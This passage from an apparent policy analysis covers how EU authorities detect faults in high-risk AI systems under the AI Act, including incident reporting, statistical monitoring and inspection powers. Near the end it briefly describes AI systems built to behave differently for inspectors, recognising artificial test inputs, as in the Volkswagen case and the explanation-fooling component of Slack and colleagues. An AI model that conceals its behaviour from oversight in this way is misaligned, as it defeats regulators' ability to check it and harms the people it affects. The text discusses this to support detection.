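People with no access to a system's data can complain under Article 85. Their complaints are a good source of information on explainability, because a rejected applicant can tell when an explanation is uninformative. They are of little use for detecting triage errors, because a patient who waits four hours does not know that software set the order of the queue or that somebody less ill was seen first.

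The Act requires authorities to take complaints into account, but it does not guarantee the complainant a decision. Germany's central office forwards each complaint to the responsible authority and tells the complainant which one. When an authority receives a complaint directly, it sends the office a copy, so the office can see every complaint in the country, even those that BaFin or a state handles. The office's six posts would be enough for about 3,000 complaints a year if each took three hours.

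Employees can report problems that outsiders cannot see, such as a test showing poor results for patients over 80 that the provider left out of its documentation. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report infringements of the Act. Under those rules, an authority must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, so a whistleblower has a stronger claim to a response than a patient who complains. But employees cannot reveal the results of a test the company never ran, and in a firm with only six engineers, managers are likely to guess who spoke to the authority.

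### The EU database and system logs

Providers must register most stand-alone high-risk systems in an EU database before selling them. The database helps an authority see which systems exist, who makes them and what they are for. If a Spanish authority finds a fault in one triage system, it can look up competing products that might have the same fault. But registration doesn't show how well a system performs after sale. Only public authorities have to register as deployers, so the database would list a public hospital that uses the triage system but not a private clinic.

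Providers must also register systems that are used in a listed area but that they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. Under the amendment, these entries no longer include the summary of the provider's reasons or the list of countries where the system is on sale. An official looking for wrongly exempted systems now has to ask each provider for its reasons. Systems for critical infrastructure are registered nationally, in a register that is not public. The Bundestag committee's version of the German law puts the Federal Network Agency in charge of that register and allows it to share entries with the responsible authorities.

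High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A log might show that the system gave the patient a score of 0.12 at 14:05 and that a nurse opened the record at 14:20, which helps to reconstruct a single case. Logs don't contain the ground-truth label, so the hospital has to link them to later diagnoses before anyone can calculate sensitivity. If a family complains after eight months, the log may no longer exist. An authority that receives a credible complaint should therefore ask for the logs before examining the complaint.

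### Fundamental-rights bodies, researchers and journalists

Equality bodies, data protection authorities and similar institutions hear from people who would not think to contact a product regulator. All 27 member states have named such bodies, from one in Hungary to 20 each in Germany, Spain and Belgium. A market surveillance authority must inform these bodies when it receives a report of an incident involving fundamental rights.

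The amendment changed how these bodies get information under Article 77. Under the original text, they could request a system's documentation directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now they ask the authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer if necessary. The new rule covers "any information or documentation" instead of only documentation, and the authority learns from each request that another public body is worried about a system. But the rule adds a step, and in a country without a market surveillance authority, an equality body has nowhere to send its request.

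Researchers and journalists can find patterns that no individual case reveals. Through a public records request, journalists at ProPublica obtained the risk scores of more than 7,000 people in Florida, which Slack and colleagues later used to test explanations. ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had received a higher-risk label, compared with 23% of white defendants. No court would have recorded this disparity as an incident.

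However, outsiders study the systems they can get data on, and the AI Act gives researchers no right of access to data about high-risk systems. Court records in Florida are public, for example, but a hospital's triage records are not. Journalists also prefer to cover systems that affect many people or have harmed someone dramatically. An authority has good reason to look at a system when outsiders report a problem with it, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that a system is sound.

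### Why poor accuracy rarely becomes an incident

In the earlier triage example, the system has a declared sensitivity of 90% but a true sensitivity of 80%, so it misses 200 of 1,000 urgent patients instead of 100. Nobody can tell whether a particular missed case is one of the extra 100, because the provider never promised to catch every case. Most of the missed patients will recover, since a nurse notices them or the illness turns out to be mild. Few of the cases therefore look like serious incidents, even though the deficiency is large.

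Explainability failures are even less likely to be reported, because a useless explanation seldom injures anyone directly. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a provider retrains a hospital triage system every night after an outbreak, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. The accuracy stays stable, but the explanations for different patients become circular and no longer help doctors talk to families. Clinicians discover this in a routine review of patient records. The provider, which has licensed the system to twelve institutions, would probably have nothing to report under Article 73. A misleading explanation could count as an incident if it breached EU rules protecting fundamental rights, but whether it did is a legal judgement that the provider and the authority may dispute for months.

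Planned sampling can fill this gap. An authority would pick 1,000 recent patients at random from the hospitals that use the system and have doctors decide, without seeing the score, who was urgent. If 100 were urgent and the system had caught 80 of them, its sensitivity would be 80%, with a plausible range of roughly 71% to 87%, below the declared 90%. The authority could find this shortfall without waiting for a death or a complaint. At ten minutes a record, the review would take about 167 hours, a tenth of one official's working year. The authority could also compare the explanations for 50 of those patients, which would quickly expose a fault like the one Ferrario describes.

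According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Market surveillance*, an authority checks samples of AI products and their technical documentation, and uses complaints to plan its checks. For AI, a sample of documents isn't enough, because it would reveal a missing declaration of conformity but not a patient the system missed. Authorities also need samples of cases, both from hospitals that have reported problems and from hospitals that have not.

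With 18 posts for market surveillance, the Federal Network Agency could not sample every system each year. It would make sense to start with widely used systems whose mistakes are hard for the affected person to notice. Triage and recruitment systems would be among the first. Recruitment has no ground-truth labels, so the authority would have to compare matched applications.

### Mandatory, voluntary and public incident records

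Mandatory reporting can cover every provider, including those that would prefer to stay silent, and the authority can ask follow-up questions. But companies that face penalties tend to report little beyond what the law clearly requires. Confidentiality rules also limit what the authority may publish, so a hospital in Lyon may not learn about a failure in Vienna unless an authority issues a warning.

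Voluntary systems can collect near misses, in which something went wrong but nobody came to harm. Pilots and other aviation staff in the United States have been able to report confidentially to NASA since 1976. NASA has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that they reported promptly. A similar channel for nurses could collect cases in which they overruled a dangerous triage score, which Article 73 does not cover. The number of reports may be a misleading measure of a hospital's safety, because a careless hospital may send none while a careful one sends 40.

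Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news reports. The public submits incidents to the non-profit AI Incident Database, usually with links to news articles, and editors review them. The OECD's monitor finds incidents by scanning news automatically. Both are open to everyone and cover countries with no reporting law, so an authority in Madrid can use them to find a failure in Boston. But they contain far more about chatbots and fake videos than about hospital software, because journalists write more about the first two. They are therefore useful for finding leads, but not for estimating how often a kind of system fails.

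The OECD has also tried to make different records comparable. In 2024 it published definitions that separate an AI incident, which causes harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. In February 2025 it published a common reporting framework of 29 criteria, most of them optional. If the EU and South Korea both recorded the type of system, the task and the kind of harm in the same way, an official could search both sets of records for triage systems that miss older patients. But the framework is voluntary, and it doesn't help officials find incidents that nobody reports.

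### Under-reporting and overlapping duties

Under-reporting has several causes that need different remedies. Hospital staff may not realise that software contributed to a death. A button in the triage software labelled "this priority was wrong" would make reporting easier, provided it sends the case to the hospital's own safety team as well as the provider. A provider may also decide too readily that its system was not the cause. The authority could require the provider to keep a list of the cases it examined and rejected, with reasons, and could check a few each year.

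A provider that never reports an incident may have an excellent system, or it may not be looking for incidents. Annual declarations would help distinguish the two. If the triage provider had to state that it served 600,000 patients, reviewed 2,000 cases and found no serious incident, the authority could judge whether that review was adequate. The Commission could also recommend in its template that providers tell the authority whenever sensitivity falls more than, say, five percentage points below the declared figure. This would catch the decline from 90% to 80% that produces few recognisable incidents. The threshold would need a minimum sample size, because a small hospital's figure can drop five points by chance.

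The opposite problem is that one event may trigger several reports. In a hypothetical case, an attacker copies patient records from a hospital and tampers with its triage system, which is a medical device. Older patients then get lower priority, and one dies. The hospital may owe a first warning to the cybersecurity authority within 24 hours and a notice to the data protection authority within 72 hours. The provider must report the death under medical device law, and the unequal treatment of older patients may require a report under the AI Act.

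Article 73 reduces some of this duplication. Under the AI Act, providers of medical devices, and of stand-alone systems already covered by equivalent EU reporting duties, report only breaches of fundamental rights. This avoids reporting the same incident twice, but it also puts the evidence in separate reports. An official who reads only AI Act reports would, for example, see a complaint about age discrimination and might not learn that a patient died.

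It would be better if providers filled in one form and the authorities distributed it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for reports about cybersecurity incidents and data breaches. If this were extended to medical devices and AI, each authority could receive the parts of a report it needs and use a common case number to find the rest. The laws would still have different deadlines, so the form should accept a short first notice that the provider completes later, as Article 73 already allows.

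Authorities that use a shared form also need permission to exchange the information recorded on it. The German bill lets them exchange personal data and trade secrets only where this is "unbedingt erforderlich", or strictly necessary, for their tasks. That limit is sensible for patient records, but if officials apply it just as strictly to product names and types of error, BaFin and the Federal Network Agency could each hold complaints about the same credit-scoring system that the other doesn't see.

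## Finding a deficiency in reports and performance data

Even when one office receives all the reports about a product, an official still has to notice the pattern. Authorities can search incident reports and complaints, which describe problems people noticed. They can also track performance data, such as the share of urgent patients a triage system identifies each month, which may reveal a decline that nobody noticed.

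### Clusters in incident reports

Drug regulators have long searched reports for clusters. Their usual method, disproportionality analysis, checks whether one kind of problem makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. Suppose an authority holds these reports:

| | Missed cases | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage system | 12 (a) | 68 (b) | 80 |
| All other AI systems | 60 (c) | 1,140 (d) | 1,200 |

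The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 0.15 ÷ 0.05 = 3

If the triage system resembled the others, about four of its 80 reports would concern missed cases, but three times as many do. The method compares shares of reports because authorities rarely know how many people each product affects.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the customary thresholds. One rule requires at least three reports (some regulators use five) and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. The other requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-square value of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the product made no difference.

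The triage system meets both rules, with an interval from about 1.7 to 5.3 and a chi-square of about 12. If the authority held only 20 reports about it, three of them on missed cases, the ratio would still be 3. But the interval would start at 1.03 and chi-square would be about 2.2, so the system would meet only one of the rules. Authorities should therefore choose their rule before they look at the data.

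Stricter thresholds save work but delay some discoveries. *Choosing thresholds for statistical signal detection with the proportional reporting ratio* reports that raising the minimum from three reports to five cut false positives by 25% and lost 12% of the true signals that regulators would have detected early. It suggests applying the higher minimum first to products whose safety profile is well established. By the same reasoning, an authority could require five reports for an old version of a triage system and three for a version released last month.

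The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, prefers raising the minimum number of reports to raising the threshold for the ratio. Its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) warns that a high ratio threshold could miss a real problem that raises the risk only moderately.

### Why a high ratio is not proof

The ratio measures how often people report a problem, which can change while the problem stays the same. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a 2026 analysis of reports on antidepressants, describes how publicity can prompt people to report events that were already known. If a newspaper writes about the triage system and nurses then send in 20 older cases of missed patients, 32 of 100 reports will concern missed cases. The ratio rises from 3 to 6.4, although the system works as before.

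The number of reports also depends on how many people use a system. If the provider doubles its sales, the authority may receive twice as many reports about a system that has not changed. The ratio corrects for this only if all kinds of report grow at the same rate, and it doesn't show whether 12 missed cases occurred among 10,000 patients or a million. Some reports don't concern a fault in the product. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found 275 reports on one blood glucose monitor, 231 labelled as malfunctions, but many of these described user error, such as using an expired test strip.

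A low ratio can also mislead. If 120 of the 200 reports were complaints about an outage at the provider, only 12 would concern missed cases, and the ratio would fall to 1.2. The choice of comparison group can change the result even more. Recruitment software has no patients to miss, so including it in the comparison raises the triage system's ratio. Suppose that all 60 missed cases in the second row of the table came from other medical alert systems, which account for 300 of the 1,200 reports. Compared with those systems alone, the triage system has a ratio of 0.15 ÷ 0.20, or 0.75, and no longer stands out.

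The European Medicines Agency found that analysing groups of similar reports separately works better in large international databases, but may not help in small ones. Reports under the AI Act will be few at first, so officials should read them individually. They can remove duplicates and check whether the patients the system missed had something in common and whether the hospitals were all running the same software version. Officials should also look into a sudden rise in reports after an update, even if the ratio is normal, because an update that makes every kind of problem more common leaves the ratio unchanged.

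### Control charts and cumulative sums

Poor accuracy seldom produces an incident report, so an authority also needs to track performance directly. One way to do this is with a control chart, which plots a measure each month and marks the range in which it would normally vary by chance alone. Factories have used such charts for about a century.

Suppose doctors review 100 urgent patients each month from hospitals that use the triage system. If the system has the declared sensitivity of 90%, it will miss 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the average, or 19 misses, so the authority investigates if there are 20 or more. A system with 90% sensitivity reaches 20 misses by chance about once in 500 months.

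If sensitivity falls abruptly to 80%, this chart raises an alarm after about two months on average. A fall to 85% takes about nine months to detect, because the system then typically misses about 15 patients, which is within the limit. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, finds such small changes faster by adding up the excess:

S(t) = the larger of 0 and [S(t − 1) + misses in month t − 12.5]

The value 12.5 is halfway between the 10 misses expected of a sound system and the 15 that the authority wants to detect. Good months lower the total, but never below zero, so a system cannot build up credit for past performance. In this example, the authority investigates when the total reaches 10.

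| Month | Misses among 100 urgent patients | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| January | 9 | 0 |
| February | 12 | 0 |
| March | 14 | 1.5 |
| April | 16 | 5 |
| May | 13 | 5.5 |
| June | 17 | 10 |

No month had 20 misses, so the control chart would not have raised an alarm. With these settings, CUSUM raises false alarms about as rarely as the chart but detects a fall to 85% in about five months instead of nine.

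Both methods need a fixed baseline, such as the declared sensitivity. If an official compares each month only with the previous one, a decline of half a percentage point a month will always look like noise, even though it adds up to six points in a year. An authority should also keep separate charts for older and younger patients.

### Drift in the inputs

Control charts of sensitivity require doctors to establish who was really urgent. Tests for drift are cheaper because most of them need only the data that go into the system. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), Dolin, Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

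- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while their relation to the right answer stays the same, as when more older patients arrive.
- Label shift is a change in how common each answer is. During a flu season, more patients have flu, but flu looks the same as before.
- Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answer. A new strain of a virus might make the same temperature and heart rate far more dangerous.

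The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to compare old and new inputs. For age, the tester calculates the share of patients below each age in both periods and finds the largest gap. If 80% of patients used to be under 75 and now only 55% are, the largest gap is at least 25 percentage points. The tester then checks whether a gap that large could easily arise by chance. Other tests compare many variables at once and can reveal, for instance, that older patients with low blood pressure have become more common.

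Drift alone does not show that a system has become less accurate. With 100,000 visits in each period, a rise in average age from 52.0 to 52.3 would be statistically significant but would hardly affect anyone's treatment. Drift can even make cases easier for a system to assess, if the new patients have more obvious symptoms. It is more dangerous to assume that a system is still accurate because its inputs have not drifted. If a new strain makes familiar symptoms more serious, the inputs may look the same as last year's, so a test of the inputs would not detect that the system is missing more patients.

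Dolin and colleagues therefore treat a change in the data and a loss of performance as separate questions with separate tests. For performance, the tester sets the largest acceptable drop in advance and raises an alarm only if the evidence shows a bigger one:

alarm if the data show that M(before) − M(now) > τ

M is a performance measure, such as sensitivity, and τ is the acceptable drop. A variant of the test compares current performance with a fixed minimum, which suits an authority that wants to enforce a declared figure. In both versions, if the sample is small, the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the system performs adequately. A hospital with 20 urgent patients a month could use a poor system for a long time without getting a statistically significant result.

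Average performance can also stay the same while errors move from one group to another. To detect this, Dolin and colleagues propose marking each answer as right or wrong and testing whether the pattern of errors across patients has changed. If the triage system got better for younger patients and worse for older ones, its overall sensitivity could remain at 90%, but this test could still pick up the change.

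### When the right answers come late or never

A hospital usually knows within days whether a patient had sepsis. A lender may wait two years to find out whether a borrower repays, and by then it may have used a faulty model for thousands of other decisions. It also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, just as an employer never learns how the candidates it rejected would have performed.

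When the real outcome takes too long to observe, an earlier measure can be used as a substitute. A lender could count missed payments in the first three months, and Dolin and colleagues mention using hospital readmission within 30 days in place of readmission within 90. But the relationship between the substitute and the real outcome can change. If a hospital begins to telephone patients after discharge, early readmissions may fall while later ones do not, and the system will appear to have changed. The substitute should therefore be compared with the real outcome from time to time.

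Label-efficient monitoring is designed to get more information from each case that an expert checks. Suppose the triage system gives 100 of 1,000 patients scores close to the threshold for urgent care. It gets 30% of these borderline cases wrong and 2% of the other 900, for an overall error rate of 4.8%. If doctors check 27 of the borderline cases and 73 of the others, they can estimate the overall rate as precisely as if they had checked about 155 patients chosen at random.

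The error rate calculation has to account for how the doctors chose the cases. They would find about 10 errors in their 100 cases, but an official who reported an error rate of 10% would be wrong by a factor of two. The right method weights the two groups by their real shares, 10% and 90%. Checking only the uncertain cases would be worse, because a system can make errors with high confidence. In the triage example, the older patients without fever may all get scores far below the threshold.

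Dolin and colleagues argue that this kind of testing should become standard for AI that makes medical predictions. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after sale. They object that clinicians now check performance by hand and irregularly, often after harm has occurred. Formal tests would set the rate of false alarms in advance, and a regulator could repeat the tests.

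There is a good case for formal tests, especially for an authority that may have to defend its findings in court. One alternative is to let the system keep learning from new data, so that it adapts before anyone needs to raise an alarm. This requires a steady supply of correct answers, which hospitals lack, and the regulator would be overseeing a system that keeps changing. Another, Bayesian change-point detection, continuously updates the probability that something has changed. It can show when a change occurred but not which patients it affected, and it depends on prior assumptions that are hard to justify in a hospital.

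The error rates hold only if the tests' assumptions do. The tests treat the patients within each period as independent, but an outbreak in a care home may bring in 12 similar patients in a week. If the system misses one of them, it will probably miss the others, and the test will overstate how much evidence there is. Repeating a test also makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if somebody runs it every month for a year. Some statistical methods stay valid however often one looks at the data, and an authority should insist on one of these for monthly monitoring.

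A scheme that collects right answers only after detecting drift in the inputs would miss concept drift in which the right answers change but the inputs don't. Authorities should ask for a small random sample of checked cases every month, even if nothing seems to have changed.

### How an alert can hide its own mistakes

A system that works can change the outcomes people use to judge it. Suppose that without alerts, 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis. The system flags 90 of those 100, and 45 other patients by mistake. Doctors treat everyone it flags, which prevents sepsis in 60 of the 90.

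| | Without treatment after alerts | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 90 | 30 |
| Flagged patients who do not | 45 | 105 |
| Unflagged patients who develop sepsis | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 90% | 75% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 67% | 22% |

The system now looks poor in the records because it helped patients. The same records can also hide a bad system's faults, because they don't distinguish the 60 successes from the 45 false alarms among the 105 flagged patients who stayed well. If false alarms doubled next year, the provider could attribute the increase in flagged patients who stayed well to successful treatment.

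Missed cases can also disappear from the records. Suppose the system identifies only 80 of 100 patients with sepsis, and doctors order blood tests mainly for those it flags. They diagnose 10 of the other 20 patients later, and the remaining 10 recover or die with no diagnosis of sepsis. The records then contain 90 cases, of which the system found 80. Even an official with full access to the hospital's data would calculate a sensitivity of 89%, close to the declared 90%, and miss that the true figure is 80%.

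The best way to find missed cases is to examine some patients the system did not flag. A hospital could give a random 2% of low-priority patients the same blood tests as high-priority ones. For patients who received treatment, reviewers can judge the urgency from what doctors knew before treatment began, although a judgement is less reliable than an outcome. When a provider releases a new version, hospitals can run it for a month without showing anyone its scores, so that they can't affect treatment, and compare the scores with what happens to patients. If the old version remains in use, its alerts will still influence the results. Withholding alerts at random would give the clearest answer, but few hospitals would do this for a condition that can kill within hours. Dolin and colleagues leave the analysis of cause and effect to future work.

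### What false alarms cost

An authority that tests 1,000 systems every month carries out 12,000 tests a year. If every system is sound and the false-alarm rate is 5%, it will get about 600 false alarms. At a rate of 0.1%, it will get about 12.

If an official needs four hours to dismiss a false alarm, 600 false alarms a year take 2,400 hours, or one and a half posts. If each one led to an 80-hour inspection, the authority would need 30 posts for false alarms alone, compared with the 18 that Germany's Federal Network Agency is due to have for all market surveillance. An authority can therefore handle a 5% false-alarm rate only if officials do a quick desk check before any inspection.

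The stricter rate also makes a real deficiency harder to detect in any one month. With 100 urgent patients a month, a test at roughly the 5% level has an 87% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. At the 0.1% level, the chance is 44%, but the chance of at least one alarm rises to 82% over three monthly tests. For most systems, waiting a little longer is better than overwhelming officials with false alarms, but an authority may prefer the looser test, despite the extra work, for systems whose errors can kill.

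The number of tests grows quickly when officials examine several groups and measures for each system. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a 2026 study of reports on two cancer drugs, tested 79 kinds of event at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, and acknowledged that about four could appear significant by chance. If an authority tested each of ten patient groups in each of its 1,000 systems, it could expect 6,000 false alarms a year. It can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, which ties the threshold to how much work the officials can handle.

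Even a good screen will mostly flag sound systems if deficiencies are rare. Suppose 2% of 1,000 systems are deficient, and a single round of screening catches 80% of them with a false-positive rate of 5%:

| | Deficient | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flagged systems, about a quarter, are deficient. That is enough to justify reading the provider's documents but far too little for a public warning. A second test of the same quality, on fresh data, would flag about 13 deficient systems and two or three sound ones, so about 84% of the systems flagged twice would be deficient. The authority would by then have missed seven of the original 20 deficient systems. The improvement also depends on the two tests' errors being unrelated, so the second test adds little if both rely on the same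 faulty diagnosis codes.

Drug regulators also close most of the signals they review. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) records that the agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025. They closed 74.4% because the evidence did not justify further analysis, and sent 2.7% to the agency's safety committee. Most of the rest were still under review or observation. A similar closure rate at an AI authority would not necessarily mean that the authority was doing anything wrong.

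### Which signal to follow up first

With 65 flagged systems and a handful of officials, somebody has to decide the order. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) bases priority on the severity and reversibility of the harm, the number of patients exposed and how often the harm is likely to occur, among other factors. It asks for the strength of the evidence when officials decide whether a signal deserves further analysis. An AI authority could combine these factors by letting severity and reversibility determine how soon it starts:

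| Worst plausible harm | When to start |
|---|---|
| Death or permanent injury | Next working day, even if the signal is weak |
| Serious harm that somebody can still put right, such as a wrongly refused benefit | Within two weeks |
| Minor or easily corrected harm | When the next month's data arrive |

Within each row, officials would rank signals by the expected number of people affected each month:

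people exposed × extra errors per person × probability that the signal is real

Suppose the triage system handles 2,000 urgent patients a month and seems to miss an extra 10% of them, but the signal has only a 25% chance of being real. The expected number of extra missed patients is 50 a month. A heart monitor used on 300 patients has the same apparent rise in errors and an 80% chance of a real fault, which gives 24 expected extra errors. Officials should start with the triage system, although the evidence against it is weaker. The probabilities will be rough guesses at first, but the authority can improve them by recording how many signals of each kind turn out to be real.

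If a recruitment system appears to wrongly reject an extra 2% of 50,000 applicants, and there is an 80% chance that the signal is real, the expected number of extra wrongful rejections is 800. The system would still rank below both medical systems, because there is no formula for how many lost interviews equal one death. A harm belongs in the middle row only if somebody can find the people affected and correct the harm. Applicants who never learn that software rejected them can't ask for a second look, so the authority may have to treat their loss as permanent. The authority should also reserve perhaps a fifth of its hours for the two lower rows, because a steady flow of medical signals could otherwise postpone them indefinitely.

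The European Medicines Agency says that signals likely to attract media attention may deserve special care. An AI authority could reasonably answer the press quickly without changing the order in which it reviews signals, because publicity already inflates the number of reports.

### Signs that detection is failing

The European Medicines Agency judges a detection system by the share of real problems it finds, the share of its signals that are real and the time it takes to produce them. An AI authority can calculate the last two from its own files. The first is harder because the authority doesn't know what it missed, but it can keep a list of deficiencies discovered in other ways. If journalists, courts or foreign regulators keep finding problems in systems the authority was already monitoring, its tests use the wrong data or its thresholds are too high.

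A lack of alarms can also be a sign of a fault. An authority that runs 12,000 tests a year with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% should get about 12 alarms even if every system is sound. If it gets none all year, something has almost certainly broken, such as a data feed that sends the same file every month. When there are too many alarms, officials begin to close them unread. A supervisor can detect this by reopening 20 randomly chosen closed alarms each quarter and asking a colleague to judge them afresh.

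Drug regulators can test their methods on adverse reactions they already know. Most kinds of AI have no comparable list of known deficiencies, so an authority would have to create its own test cases. For example, it could take last year's records from a triage system, change the system's answers so that it misses an extra 10% of patients over 80 from March onwards, and give the altered data to the monitoring team without telling them. If the team has not noticed by September, it would probably have missed a real decline too.

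## When a regulator may order an inspection

A monitoring team mostly sees incident reports, complaints and hospital records from outside the company. The provider of the triage system holds the rest, including its test results, training data and code. It may hand these over when an official asks. If it doesn't, the authority needs a legal power to demand them or collect them itself.

National authorities in the EU get most of their powers from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a general law on checking products after sale. Article 74 of the AI Act extends that law to AI systems and adds rules on data and code. Most of these powers do not require suspicion, but Article 14 of the regulation requires authorities to act in proportion to the actual or potential harm. The more a step intrudes on a company, the stronger the authority's reasons should be.

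### Checks that need no suspicion

Under Article 11 of the regulation, authorities decide what to check based on risk. They consider the possible hazards, the company's record, complaints and media reports. An authority could therefore check a triage system simply because triage errors can be fatal.

The authority would normally start with documents, and it can order the provider to supply technical documentation and data about compliance. It can also ask how many copies the provider has sold and which of its other products share the same technical characteristics. If the provider sells the same model to ambulance services, for example, their copies probably have the fault too.

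Authorities may also buy a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it. For triage software, an official could subscribe in the name of a small clinic and submit invented patient cases. This helps because a company can program software to behave differently for inspectors than for customers. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, whose software detected laboratory tests and cut emissions only during them.

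### When an authority has to investigate

Investigation becomes mandatory when the evidence of a risk is strong enough. Under Article 79, in the version on ai-act-law.eu, an authority with "sufficient reason to consider" that an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it against all the Act's requirements. The authority must pay particular attention to vulnerable groups, and the companies involved must cooperate. A risk here means potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, so a triage system would not qualify just because it misses a few patients, as all such systems do.

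The Act does not define "sufficient reason". In the earlier screening example, about a quarter of the systems flagged once were deficient, compared with about 84% of those flagged twice. Two positive tests should be enough to justify inspecting any system. One should arguably be enough for a system whose errors can kill, because a mistaken suspicion at this stage only takes up some of the provider's staff time.

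If the triage system is a medical device, the authority instead follows the procedure in medical device law, as long as that procedure gives equivalent protection. Until December 2027, an evaluation of a stand-alone system can't cover accuracy or robustness.

Article 80 covers systems that a provider has classified as not high-risk although their use is on the Act's list. Suppose a company claims that its recruitment software only does preparatory work, such as sorting application files. An authority with sufficient reason to doubt this must evaluate the classification, and the provider must hand over its written reasons on request. One output will often be enough to settle the classification, because the Act treats any listed system that profiles people as high-risk. If the software scores applicants on their likely performance, the exemption does not apply. A provider that misclassified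 its system to avoid the rules can be fined.

Authorities can search the EU database for wrongly labelled systems without suspecting anyone. They should probably do so regularly, because such systems may have no post-market monitoring that could reveal a problem.

### Inspecting remotely or on site

Article 14 lets authorities make unannounced inspections and enter premises that a company uses for its business. It sets no threshold of suspicion, but national law may require a judge's permission.

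Article 74 allows authorities to inspect remotely. An official in Vienna might watch on a shared screen while an engineer in Lyon retrieves the system's results for patients over 80. This is cheap and fast, but the engineer controls what appears on the screen. A visit is worth the extra cost when officials need to question several people separately or fear that somebody will delete records.

The Act also applies these powers to deployers, so an authority can inspect the hospital as well as the provider. For the triage system, the hospital is often the better place to start because it has the logs and the diagnoses, and its staff can show how they use the scores.

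### Data first, source code last

Article 74, as published by the Future of Life Institute, gives authorities "full access" to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data sets its provider used for training, validation and testing. The access must be relevant and limited to what they need for their work. To find out why a triage system misses older patients, for example, an official could first ask how many training cases there were in each age group. If only 400 of 200,000 patients were over 85, that may explain the problem without anyone opening a medical record.

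The right applies only against providers. A recruitment company that rents a language model can't hand over training data it has never had. The 2026 amendment requires the company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. An authority should ask for that agreement early to see what the company can obtain from its supplier.

For source code, the authority must make a reasoned request, and two conditions must both hold:

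1. The authority needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and robustness.
2. It has exhausted the tests and checks that it can base on the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

Strong evidence of a deficiency does not always satisfy the first condition. If patient records from ten hospitals already show a sensitivity of 80% instead of the declared 90%, the authority doesn't need the code to establish the shortfall.

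The conditions for an inspection are easier to meet when someone may have designed the system to deceive. For example, a system may perform well on every invented patient but badly on real ones, and the documentation may not explain the difference. The software may contain a component that recognises artificial inputs, like the one Slack and colleagues built to fool explanation methods. Testing the system on more invented patients would not show whether it has such a component, but reading the code might.

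The word "or" in the second condition means that an authority need not run every possible test. A provider can still cause delay by proposing another test. The request should therefore list the tests that officials ran, what they found and which question remains unanswered.

Source code may also be less useful than it sounds, because a neural network's answers depend largely on its weights, the millions of learned numbers that a short program loads. Article 74 does not mention weights, while the Commission's rules on evaluating general-purpose models list them separately from source code. A provider could therefore argue that national authorities have no right to the weights. An authority could answer that Article 14 entitles it to data on a product's technical aspects, but designing tests that don't need the weights would be safer.

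### The AI Office's own powers

The AI Office has all the powers of a national authority over the systems it supervises, and some extra ones. The amendment sets them out in Articles 75a to 75d, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. The AI Office may open a formal investigation when it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach, and it must then notify the company. But it can use its powers before opening an investigation, on its own initiative or after a complaint, so the threshold limits formal investigations much more than fact-finding.

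Suppose a model developer sells a recruitment system based on its own model, and several women complain about unexplained low scores. The AI Office can ask the developer for information by simple request or by decision. The developer may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, it can be fined for giving false or misleading information. A decision obliges the developer to answer, and it can also be fined for an incomplete reply, but it can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice. A simple request makes sense if the developer has cooperated before.

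During an inspection, officials may enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and record the answers. They may also seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires. They must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, but they don't have to do so in advance. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary.

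Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach and how serious it would be, but can't demand the case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision. A national court therefore can't block an EU investigation just because it would have decided differently, but the judge has to rely on the AI Office's own account of the evidence.

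The power of entry covers only premises in the EU. If a developer has its engineers in California and a sales office in Dublin, inspecting the Dublin office may reveal little. The AI Office can instead order the company to give access to the system, explain it, and keep any data and documents needed for the investigation. It can also appoint outside experts and auditors, or borrow specialists from national authorities.

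On the usual reading of the clause, a company that refuses can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. A company with a yearly turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day, would pay up to €500,000 for each day it refused.

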